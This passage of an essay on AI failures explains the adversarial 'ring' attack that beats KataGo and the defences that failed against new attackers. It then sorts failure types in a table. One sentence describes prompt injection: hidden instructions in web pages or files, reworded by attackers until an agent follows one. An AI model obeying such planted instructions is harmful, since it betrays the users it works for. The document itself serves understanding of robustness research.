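The exam's designers looked for questions that models get wrong, and Google DeepMind is now offering the public $50,000 in prizes for finding more. An opponent who wants a system to fail can search much harder, as Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

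The attacker's most effective strategy is to let KataGo's stones form a closed loop around some of the attacker's stones, then surround the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts can learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, and such loops seldom matter in games between strong players.

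Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). One trained the program on hand-made positions that contained the trick. Another alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them. The third switched the program's neural network to a transformer. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring.

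This strongly supports Marcus's picture of networks, because the defended programs had trained on examples of the ring and still did not learn a general rule about it. But KataGo's experience, though enormous, was confined to one game, so the experiments do not test whether broad pretraining would help.

They also show why average performance is a poor guide when someone is searching for failures. Suppose one position in ten million causes a program to make a losing mistake, and a game has 200 positions. In ordinary play, the program will make that mistake about once in 50,000 games. An opponent who knows how to reach the position can cause the mistake in almost every game. Language-model agents face a similar threat from web pages or files with hidden instructions, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version works.

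### Which of these failures depend on novelty

| Failure | Most likely cause | Does it depend on novelty? |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional wrong answers to easy text questions | Reliability gap, concentrated in a few kinds of question | Hardly |
| Miscounting objects or misjudging directions in a picture | Information lost between the picture and the answer, perhaps from lack of practice | Hardly |
| Reading "cirto" as "grito" | Bias towards likely words | Yes, because the expected word would have caused no error |
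| Unfinished professional jobs | Accumulated and unnoticed mistakes, plus some missing specialist knowledge | Partly |
| Ignorance of a particular workplace | Coverage gap | Yes |
| Losing to the ring in Go | Coverage gap at first, then failure to learn a general rule | Yes |

Professional jobs are the hardest to classify because a single score combines all three kinds of gap. Experimenters could separate the three with the tests from the card-game example.

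New information affects the two clearest coverage gaps in the table very differently. A capable model can often use a client's preferences as soon as someone writes them down in a sentence. KataGo's developers could state the rule about the ring just as briefly, but KataGo cannot read, and thousands of examples did not teach it that rule.
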